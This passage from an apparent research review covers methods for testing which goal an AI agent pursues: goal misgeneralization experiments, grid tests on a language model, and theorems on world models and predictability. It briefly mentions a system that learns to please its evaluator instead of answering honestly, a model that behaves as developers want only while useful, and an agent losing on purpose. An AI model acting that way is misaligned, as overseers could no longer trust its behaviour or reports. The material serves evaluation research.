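| Excess habit | Insensitive only after long training | Good | Sensitive again |

Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on the last column. A language model has read descriptions of habits in its training data, so it might reproduce the expected behaviour without forming a habit. Changing its internal activity while keeping the input the same avoids this problem, but works only if the researchers can find separate components for habits and for goal-directed choice. As a control, they would also give an untrained copy of the agent a description in words of the trained agent's history. If the copy behaves the same way, reading about the training was enough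 to produce the effect.

No devaluation test of this kind on a language model agent appears to have been published, but some recent studies include parts of one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven language models pairs of prompts that set the same task, such as writing an essay or translating from Chinese, and differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded. For example, success might save a number of lives in one country or another. Judges who did not know about these consequences compared the two pieces of work. The paper reports that the models did not reliably produce better work when success would lead to an outcome they preferred.

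If a model does no better on an essay when told that the essay will save lives, it looks insensitive to the value of the outcome, but this is weak evidence of habit. The model may already be doing its best in both cases, or may not believe that an essay will save anyone. A better test would be to have the model choose between two tasks with different outcomes, because even a model that always makes a full effort would have to give up one outcome to get the other.

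*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that is closer to a change of reward. The researchers distorted the rewards of reinforcement learning agents during training to produce behaviour resembling seven psychiatric disorders, then removed the distortion. Some of the abnormal behaviour disappeared, but learned avoidance persisted because the agents kept to a safe policy that continued to work and never encountered the evidence that would have changed it.

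A planner could also show this avoidance, which the paper calls a self-reinforcing habit. Suppose the right-hand door once gave an agent electric shocks and now leads to food worth 10, while the left-hand door always gives food worth 1. Even a careful planner will always choose left if it believes the shocks continue. We can test whether the agent is planning by showing it what is now behind the right-hand door. A planner would switch at its next choice, but an agent with a habit might keep choosing left.

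An agent can also stick to a goal for too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated a game in which players collect three kinds of marine animal to fill as many nets as possible. Unlike the persistence that Lee and McShea measure, persistence in this game can be a fault, because the best player switches nets when another becomes more valuable. GPT-5 was more persistent than human players. Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, switched more often than the game required.

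Language model agents also repeat themselves, like Fabre's wasp. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) observed agents that sometimes went in loops, both in a grid and in WebShop, a simulated online shop where they had up to 15 steps to buy a product that matched a description. The paper examines whether agents that choose poor actions have failed to work out how good the available actions are, and its title indicates that they can represent these values without using them. Such an agent might correctly identify which action leads to the right product and still choose a different one, so a tester needs to check its actions as well as its knowledge.

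## Choosing changes that show which goal is pursued

Suppose an agent in a video game always runs to a coin at the right-hand end of the level. It may be heading for the coin or for the end of the level. If it would reach the coin in 90% of runs either way, even ten thousand runs would give no evidence about which it is heading for. Suppose a tester then moves the coin. An agent heading for the coin would still collect it in 90% of runs, while one heading for the end would collect it by chance in only 50%. Collecting the coin in exactly nine of ten runs is about 40 times as likely for an agent heading for the coin as for one heading for the end.

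A change is therefore informative when rival accounts of the policy predict different results. New starts and single walls could not separate policies B and C on the 5 by 5 grid because the rival accounts predicted the same results under those changes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that fits more than one goal may produce an agent that remains capable in other environments but pursues the wrong goal there. This applies to a system rewarded for answers that an evaluator approves. The system may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve instead of answering honestly, even if the evaluator is right every time during training.

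### The coin at the end of the level

The opening example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin ends the run and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach.

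The trained agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Its skill is important evidence because an agent that fell into the first pit would also have missed the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would collect an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline. That might mean the coin attracted it a little, but a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), found a 3.63% advantage for a similar agent and suggests that the agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

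Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

Moving the coin does not show what the original agent was pursuing instead. It could have been moving right or looking for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested these explanations using a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued right every time, which fits a goal of moving right but not one of reaching the wall.

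The training system also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the runs with the permeable wall, its estimates were highest just before the agent passed through the wall. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so a tester who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

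*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) considers placing the coin directly in front of the agent. An agent that goes to the end of the level only to get the coin would then have no reason to go there. According to the paper, the original agent goes to the end anyway, while an agent trained with coins in many places does not. The run must continue after the agent collects the coin so that the tester can see what it does next.

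### Corners, colours and cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in generated mazes, always with the cheese in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region at the top right, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16 squares across. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

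In another maze task, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not learn to seek a fixed position instead. But the line's colour and shape always appeared together in training, so the agent could learn to pursue either one. The researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 mazes, excluding those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training reward did not distinguish between them.

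*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects within the 500-step limit. Reaching an object is therefore poor evidence that the agent wants it. The study used a 5 by 5 maze without dead ends to make the objects more comparable, and reported the agents' preferences separately from their capabilities.

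A policy can pursue both the corner and the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco's networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. They ran the network in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. These mazes have no loops, so an agent going to the corner can't pass the cheese by accident.

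The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. In many of the others it headed for the corner, though in some it reached neither. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the network would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% if they had always guessed that it would. The network was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or from the square where the two paths divided.

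Besides the number of steps, the straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the network's choice, although the agent can't walk through walls. If the network had both goals and pursued whichever took fewer steps to reach, only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. The evidence is thin, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy of the predictions only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and they are cautious about whether the distance causes the choice.

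They also changed activity inside the network. Eleven of the 128 channels in one middle layer seemed to track the cheese's location, so the researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, though moving the real cheese worked better. This is good evidence that the network used information about the cheese's location to choose its route.

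These networks are small and old by current standards, but the question they raised is still open. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 different ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether we can predict an agent's behavior in new environments from its training. It reports that its method fits the data well. If the method works for larger systems, testers could use its predictions to decide which environments to try first.

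### A language model on transformed grids

Arghal and colleagues applied the same approach to a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They used grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cells and six wall densities, from an open grid to a maze without loops. They generated 10 grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the model 10 times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. They gave the model the whole grid as text and prompted it to reach the target in as few steps as possible.

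They then compared each grid with versions changed in four ways. The table lists these changes, with p-values from a paired test. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Accuracy is the share of moves that were optimal.

| Change | Success rate: p | Success rate: effect size | Accuracy: p | Accuracy: effect size |
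|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.582 | 0.059 | 0.784 | 0.022 |
| Rotation | 0.311 | 0.103 | 0.838 | 0.016 |
| Start and target exchanged | 0.391 | 0.085 | 0.179 | 0.109 |
| Transposition | 0.949 | 0.006 | 0.602 | 0.042 |

None of the differences is significant, and the effect sizes are small. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour depends on information relevant to the task rather than on incidental features of the grids.

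These four changes are useful because they preserve the grid's size, its wall density and the length of the shortest route. The model's accuracy varied a great deal with difficulty, so if a tester moved the target to a harder place and the model failed, we could not tell whether it lacked the ability or the goal. The researchers had this problem when they hid parts of the grid until the agent came near. Both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1 Thinking, a leading model at the time, retraced their steps and entered known dead ends, so the researchers left those grids out of the study.

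Even so, a maze that is equally hard in theory may not be equally hard for the model. The model reads the grid row by row, so neighbouring cells in a column are a whole row apart in the text, farther than neighbouring cells in a row. Transposing the grid turns a mostly horizontal route into a mostly vertical one. If performance had dropped, the tester would still have had to find out whether the model's goal or the way it reads the grid caused the drop.

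### Why no significant difference is not the same as no difference

A test can miss a real effect. Suppose the difference in success rate between a grid and its transformed version has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across pairs. With 300 pairs, the average difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the transformation lowered the success rate by 3 points on average, about 60% of such experiments would find no significant difference.

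To support a claim of invariance, the tester should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule it out. With the invented figures, an observed difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −3.4 to +3.4 points, which would rule out a difference of 5 points but not one of 2. Arghal and colleagues report significance tests and effect sizes, but no such check.

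Real differences can also cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of runs when the target is to its right and 75% when it is to its left, and half of the original grids have the target on each side. Reflecting the grids changes the success rate on each one by 20 points, but the average stays at 85% because as many grids become easier as become harder. Testing more grids would not reveal the bias. The tester could discover it by sorting the grids by the direction of the target before reflecting them, or by checking whether the success rate on individual grids changes more after reflection than it does when the agent repeats the same grid.

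### A key that opens nothing

The model rarely moved off the best route towards the useless key, and it may sometimes have done so by chance. Of all its moves, 97.2% were optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key.

The prompt explained that keys open doors, and when a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. The detours are therefore harder to dismiss as confusion about the rules, although the model might still have believed that a door would appear later.

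A third grid had two equally short routes to the target, with a useless key on one of them. The control grid was identical but had no key.

| | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 67.3% | n/a |

The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% is weak evidence of distraction. With about 100 runs of each kind, chance alone would often produce a gap of four points, and the share of optimal moves rose slightly. The 67.3% is more suggestive, since an agent with no interest in the key might choose each route about half the time. But the model might have preferred that route anyway, for example because it tends to go up before it goes right. To check this, we would need to know how often it passed through the same cell when the key was absent, which the paper doesn't report.

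### What the internal maps and plans add

The maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded from the model's internal activity were about 75% accurate before the model reasoned about its move and about 60% accurate afterwards. To look for plans, the researchers also trained a small decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it could not use its earlier predictions to guess the later ones. The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5% from activity after it, compared with 25% by guessing. Longer plans were slightly easier to decode before the reasoning. The first five moves were all correct in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from a broad picture of the grid to the choice of the next move.

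The decoded plans show that the model has information about the target and its own next steps, but they don't show which of two goals it is pursuing. The researchers decoded plans only for the ordinary task with a single target. Decoding them on a grid with a useless key would be more informative, because a detour planned from the start would suggest a second goal, while one that appeared only when the key was close would suggest a distraction.

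Their edits to the model's activity are also less informative than those of Mini and colleagues, because the edits changed the model's move only when they covered every layer. Replacing so much of the activity at once is a weak test of any particular account of the model's goal.

### An order for the tests

Suppose an agent always finds a yellow triangular tile in the same place, in the middle of a large room. A tester can try five changes:

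1. *Vary the start.* The agent begins somewhere else, at about the same distance from the tile.
2. *Block the usual route.* The tester leaves another route open, preferably one of similar length.
3. *Separate the cues.* The tester replaces the tile with a red triangle and a yellow square, both away from the usual place.
4. *Move the goal.* The original tile returns, but in new places.
5. *Add a decoy.* The tester puts a key in the room that has no use.

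The table shows where six imaginary agents go first.

| What the agent does | New start | Route blocked | Cues separated | Tile moved | Key added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed sequence of moves | Wrong place | Stuck | Usual place | Usual place | Tile |
| Makes a stored move in each cell | Tile | Stuck | Usual place | Usual place | Tile |
| Plans a route to the usual place | Tile | Tile | Usual place | Usual place | Tile |
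| Plans a route to anything yellow | Tile | Tile | Yellow square | Tile | Tile |
| Plans a route to any triangle | Tile | Tile | Red triangle | Tile | Tile |
| The same, but keys attract it | Tile | Tile | Red triangle | Tile | Key |

The first two changes test whether the agent can still find its way in unfamiliar conditions. They should come first because a failure on the later tests is hard to interpret without them. If an agent gets stuck behind any unfamiliar wall, its failure to reach a moved tile is weak evidence about its goal. A new start is the milder of the two changes because the layout stays the same as in training.

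The tester separates the cues before moving the goal in order to know what to move. For the agent that follows colour, the goal is anything yellow, and a tester who moved a red triangle around the room would wrongly conclude that the agent had no goal. The fourth test is still necessary because an agent that has only ever seen yellow triangles might recognise neither of the two new objects and go to the usual place by default. If it then finds the original tile wherever the tester puts it, the usual place was not its goal.

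Decoys come last because a tester could try any number of objects. The best decoy is one that training could have made attractive. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed one key per chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. They then provided twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. A tester should also put a neutral object, such as a stone, in the same place as the decoy to check that the agent isn't just exploring anything new.

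Agents that pass all five tests may still differ. None of the changes alters what the tile is worth to the agent, as outcome devaluation does. An agent with two goals, like the network in the cheese maze, may also appear to have only one if the tester tries each change only once.

### How the mix of environments changes the verdict

When the tester combines results into a single score, the verdict depends on what proportion of the environments distinguish the candidate goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger as a shift in which almost none of the training levels distinguish the true goal from a substitute, but almost all of the levels in later use do.

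Suppose an agent in CoinRun ignores the coin, but always collects it when it is at the end of a level and bumps into it half the time when it is elsewhere. If the coin is in a random place in 2% of the test levels, the agent collects it in 99% of all test levels. If the coin is in a random place in every level, the same agent collects it in 50%. Moving the coin in 2% of levels can make a large difference in training, even though it has little effect on a test score, because 2% of 100,000 training levels is 2,000 levels in which the learner gets more reward by looking for the coin.

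The cheese network's 71.4% also depends on the mixture of mazes. Suppose the network reaches the cheese in 95% of mazes when the cheese is near the point where the paths divide and in 40% when it is far away. These invented rates give 71.4% if the cheese is near in 57% of the mazes. A tester who put the cheese near in 90% of mazes would report about 90%, and one who put it near in 10% would report about 46%. One tester could call the network a cheese-seeker and the other a corner-seeker, though both counted correctly, so it is better to report the two rates separately.

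The right weights for the test environments depend on what the tester wants to know. To predict how often a policy will succeed in use, the tester should weight each environment by how often the policy will meet it. To find out what the policy's goal is, the tester should put most of the weight on environments where the candidate goals would lead to different outcomes, even if those environments are rare in practice. Mixing these purposes produces misleading scores, because a policy can do very well in ordinary use while pursuing a different goal.

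Extreme environments can be especially informative. If the network goes to the corner even when the cheese is one step off its path, the cheese can have little influence on its route. The same is true of the corner if the network goes to the cheese even when that adds 30 steps. But the agent may also be incompetent in an extreme layout, so researchers need to compare its behavior there with its behavior in an equally difficult layout where both goals lead to the same place.

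Judging a policy only by its worst environment also ignores its results in the others. The same problem arises when researchers train agents on the levels with the largest regret, which is the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning can stop too early because the training process keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve and neglects others where it could. The paper's solution keeps the worst-case guarantee and improves performance on other levels. A tester can similarly compare policies on their worst environments first, then use the remaining environments to break ties.

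### If the tester can choose any environment

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximizing. In a single environment, many rewards usually fit the behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how much a tester could learn about an idealized agent's reward by choosing its environments freely.

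Different rewards can explain the same behaviour for two reasons. The first is that they differ only in their units. If we double every reward or add 5 to it, the agent behaves identically in every environment, so there is nothing to discover. The second is that the rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in the one we chose. Only this second ambiguity is a real problem, and more experiments can remove it.

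In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a place x and passes through another place y on the way. The agent may find only x rewarding, or both x and y. Its behavior in a maze with different walls shows that it also values y. In another maze, the agent prefers y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 20%, this implies that y is worth at least about a fifth as much as x.

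If the tester can choose any rules for how actions lead from one state to another, Amin and Singh prove that a small number of environments is enough. Their method has two stages:

1. *Find the best and worst states.* The tester pairs the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates.
2. *Measure the rest.* In every other state, the agent can either stay or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. The tester adjusts the odds until staying and gambling are equally attractive, which gives the value of that state on a scale from 0 to 1.

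The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. For the 25 cells of a 5 by 5 grid, five environments identify the best cell and five more identify the worst. Another six measure all the other cells to within 0.01, so 16 environments are enough.

Identifying an agent's goal is harder when the tester can only build walls. Amin and Singh simulated agents on 10 by 10 grids where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing, and measured the largest error in the estimated value of any cell. With a single maze, the best of many attempts had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the error was at least 0.97 when they chose the mazes at random, and 0.27 when they chose each maze by how many of the remaining possibilities it was sure to eliminate. The second method needed only 16 mazes to match the best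 random one. A tester should therefore choose each change after seeing the last result, rather than fix the whole list in advance.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every environment, including those it has never seen, and its reward must stay the same. The tester must know the rules of each environment and, in the simplest version, what the agent would do in every state. Arghal and colleagues doubt that such conditions hold for language-model agents. Most trained policies would not behave optimally in every environment, since even a planner that always finds the tile goes wrong if someone swaps its left and right controls.

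The choice of states also limits which goals the method can detect. If a state is just the agent's position, no fixed set of rewards can represent the goal of reaching a tile that moves. The tester has to include the tile's position too, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 states but raises the number of environments only from 16 to 26. The method still can't detect a goal that depends on something the states leave out, such as the tile's colour.

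No experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that doesn't care. Amin and Singh exclude this possibility by assumption, but it matters when the other assumptions fail. The cheese network's choices seem to depend on both how near the cheese looks and how many steps away it is, so there may be no fixed reward for which they are all optimal. In that case, each new maze would rule out more rewards until only indifference remained. A tester who got this result should doubt that the network behaves optimally before concluding that it has no goal.

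## What success across environments implies about the agent

Amin and Singh's tester knows the environment and wants to find the agent's goal. The results below concern the reverse problem, in which we know the agent's goal and want to find what it must know about its environment to keep achieving that goal when the environment changes. They assume success across a much larger set of changes than anyone could try, because a finite table could reproduce any finite record of success.

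They measure success by *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable result. If π is the agent's policy, π* is the best possible policy and U is the utility, then

regret = E[U under π*] − E[U under π]

Suppose reaching a tile is worth 1, and the best policy reaches it 90% of the time on a slippery floor. An agent that reaches it 85% of the time has a regret of 0.05. If walls surround the tile, every policy has a competence of 0 and a regret of 0, so failing at something impossible doesn't increase an agent's regret.

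### Why changed environments require causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and how probable each value of a variable is given its direct causes. Unlike a list of correlations, it predicts what will happen if someone changes a variable.

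Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The ground is wet on 90% of rainy days and on 20% of days without rain, because of a sprinkler. Each day an agent bets on whether the ground is wet or dry, without looking, and wins 1 point if right. The ground is wet on 41% of days, so the best bet is "dry".

The same weather records would fit a model in which wet ground causes rain. An agent with this backwards model bets "dry" too, and has no regret on ordinary days. But suppose someone seeds the clouds so that it is certain to rain, and tells the agent. The ground is now wet with probability 0.9, so the best bet is "wet". In the backwards model, rain has no effect on the ground, so the agent still bets "dry" and wins only 10% of the time, which gives it a regret of 0.8.

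The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility, but does not affect any other variable that the utility depends on. A bet on the ground doesn't make it wet.
- No single decision is best whatever the state of the environment.
- The agent knows what has changed, but has no chance to practise afterwards.
- The changes include every *local intervention* on every variable, and every random mixture of these. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, or alters its value by a rule that ignores the other variables.
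- Whoever recovers the causal model knows the agent's utility function.

Under these assumptions, for almost all decision tasks, the optimal decisions across all the changes determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect the utility, including those the agent can't observe. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

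The second assumption excludes the fixed sequence on the 5 by 5 grid when only the start varies, because the same moves reach the corner from every cell. The third assumption makes the agent's task easier than it is under Kosoy's criterion, where the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that can succeed without this information can also succeed with it, by ignoring it, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does.

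The first assumption means that the theorem doesn't strictly cover agents moving through a grid, such as a maze. Each move changes the agent's position, which affects what its next move can achieve. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Reading the model from the agent's bets

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose we know the payoffs but nothing about rain or sprinklers. We tell the agent that we will prevent rain with probability q, and will otherwise soak the ground with a hose. The agent bets "wet" if q is 0 and "dry" if q is 1. At some value in between, the two bets are equally good.

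If p is the unknown chance that the ground is wet when there is no rain, the overall chance that it is wet is pq + (1 − q). The agent is indifferent when this equals 1/2, so p = 1 − 1/(2q). We vary q and see the agent switch at q = 0.625, which gives p = 0.2.

We can find the other numbers in the same way:

1. We cause rain with probability q and otherwise dry the ground. The agent switches at q = 0.556, so the ground is wet with probability 0.9 when it rains. Since 0.9 differs from 0.2, rain must affect the ground.
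2. We leave the weather alone with probability q and otherwise use the hose. The agent switches at q = 0.847, so the ground is wet on 41% of ordinary days. It must therefore rain on (0.41 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 30% of days.

We have now recovered the whole model from bets alone. The general proof also starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes one at a time.

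Real agents have some regret, which makes their switching point less exact. In the first experiment, an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so our estimate of p could be anything from 0.11 to 0.27. Richens and Everitt prove that, as long as regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. We may also miss weak causal links. If rain only raised the chance of wet ground from 20% to 25%, we might not detect any link from the bets of an agent with a regret of up to 0.1.

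Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to work out good decisions after any of these changes, and for any utility that depends on its variables.

### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their agent chooses each action based on the goal it is given and what has happened so far. Unlike the betting agent, it can move around and change the state of its environment. The environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can observe it fully.

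A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the workshop and then pressing a button, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that such an agent's policy determines the probability P of every transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

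√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method again gives the agent a choice between two options. Suppose a robot on an icy floor tries to step from one cell to the next. It gets there 70% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. We give it this goal: "Either go up first, then try the step ten times and succeed at most k times, or go down first, then try it ten times and succeed more than k times." The robot can go back and try again, but it can't control the ice. Its first move therefore shows which result it is more likely to achieve.

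For k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so a perfect agent goes down. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it goes up. The change at k = 7 suggests a success probability of about 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must make the same choices, because in both cases the worse option is less than 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could first go up at k = 6, 7 or 8, which would make our estimate less precise.

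The table shows the largest possible error for a transition with a probability of 0.5.

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An agent that performs only a tenth as well as possible must still have learned a great deal if its goals are very long. But it can still be inaccurate about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, even a perfect agent with goals of depth 501 may have an error of 0.006 in its estimate, more than half the true probability.

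Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. Even so, the average error was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough in practice, at least in small environments.

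Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only pursues outcomes that its next action can bring about, it can be optimal even though its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. Suppose one lever is more likely to light a lamp than another, and the agent always pulls the better one. It would do the same whether the chances were 2% and 1% or 99% and 1%. The agent only has to rank its options, whereas the robot on the ice had to compare the probabilities of results built up over many attempts.

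The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for failure rates below 1/2. Above that, an agent could toss a coin for its first move and then do its best. One of the two results must occur, so the agent would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy. We would learn nothing from its first move. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything, and shows that goals with two alternative sequences are enough.

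### From a model to a goal

Neither theorem supports the conclusion that an agent with a model of its environment must be using it to pursue a goal.

"Contains" has a weak meaning here. For the robot on the ice, a table with one entry for each k from 0 to 10 could give the right first move every time. The table contains the probability 0.7 in the sense that we can work it out from the entry where "down" changes to "up". The process that produced the table had to take the ice into account, but an agent that looks up its moves does no planning. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

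The theorems also take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which finds a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a goal from a policy and a model. Their method finds a model from a policy and a goal, so its result can't be evidence for that goal.

The bets on wet ground show what goes wrong if we know neither. We inferred a 20% chance of wet ground from the switch at q = 0.625 by assuming that both kinds of correct bet were worth 1 point to the agent. If the agent valued a correct "dry" twice as much as a correct "wet", the same switch would mean it put the chance at 47%. To tell these cases apart, we could soak the ground with a known probability and dry it otherwise. An agent that values both kinds of correct bet equally would switch when the probability of "wet" is 1/2, while one that values a correct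 "dry" twice as much would switch at 2/3. But this requires a separate experiment to measure the agent's preferences, and it works only if the agent believes the odds we announce.

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the environment varies while the task stays the same. Low regret shows that the agent is good at this task, but we chose the task, and the agent could use the same causal model for many others. For example, an agent that bets well on whether the ground is wet also knows enough to lose every bet on purpose.

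In the later theorem, the agent pursues whichever goal we supply. If it goes to the tile when asked to and avoids the tile when asked to, neither reaching nor avoiding it can be a fixed goal of its own. The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent's goal is to do as it is told. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a different goal could still behave as its developers want while this was useful to it.

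The theorems concern only whether an agent knows what its actions lead to, not whether it desires those outcomes, as Dolan and Dayan also required. They still help rule out explanations, because an agent that passes such demanding tests can't be relying on a few responses that ignore how its environment works.

Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent that knows how they change can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only when someone intervenes on one of them, as with the artificial rain.

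### How far familiar environments constrain new ones

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much testers can infer about what an agent will do in new environments from seeing it in a few others. They assume that the agent has a causal model and chooses whatever maximizes expected utility under that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where we observed it. They call the agent weakly predictable in a new environment if we can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one.

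Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called old and new, so that as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 1 in 40% of patients.

| Share of all patients | Old treatment | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| At level 1 and recover | 20% | 40% |
| At level 1 and don't recover | 20% | 0% |
| Not at level 1 and recover | 20% | 20% |
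| Not at level 1 and don't recover | 40% | 40% |

The new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one 40%, so the AI chooses the new one. It then has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Among the earlier patients, the new treatment cured everyone at that level, so it may seem obvious that the AI will choose it again.

But we have no data on how the other 60% of patients would respond at level 1. With a given treatment, all of them might recover, or none might. The new treatment could therefore cure between 40% and 100% of patients, and the old one between 20% and 80%. The new treatment's cure rate could be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than the old one's to 80 points higher, so we can't rule out an AI choosing either treatment. For example, an AI whose beliefs fit all the data might expect the new treatment to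 cure 40% and the old one 80%, and would then choose the old one.

The range depends on how common the new conditions were in the old environment. If the treatments worked equally well at level 1 but more than two thirds of patients had already been at that level, the new treatment's lowest possible cure rate would be above the old one's highest, so we could be sure that the AI would not choose the old treatment. Observing the agent in more environments also narrows the range. If we tell the agent that something has changed but not how, we can't rule out any decision, however much data we have.

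Bellot and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. For each treatment, the table gives a lower bound on how much better the AI might think it is than the other. A positive number in either column would rule out the other treatment.

| What we assume about the AI | New over old | Old over new |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, and recovery is its goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
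| Its goal is something else, which it achieves in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its goal has no known connection with recovery | −1 | −1 |

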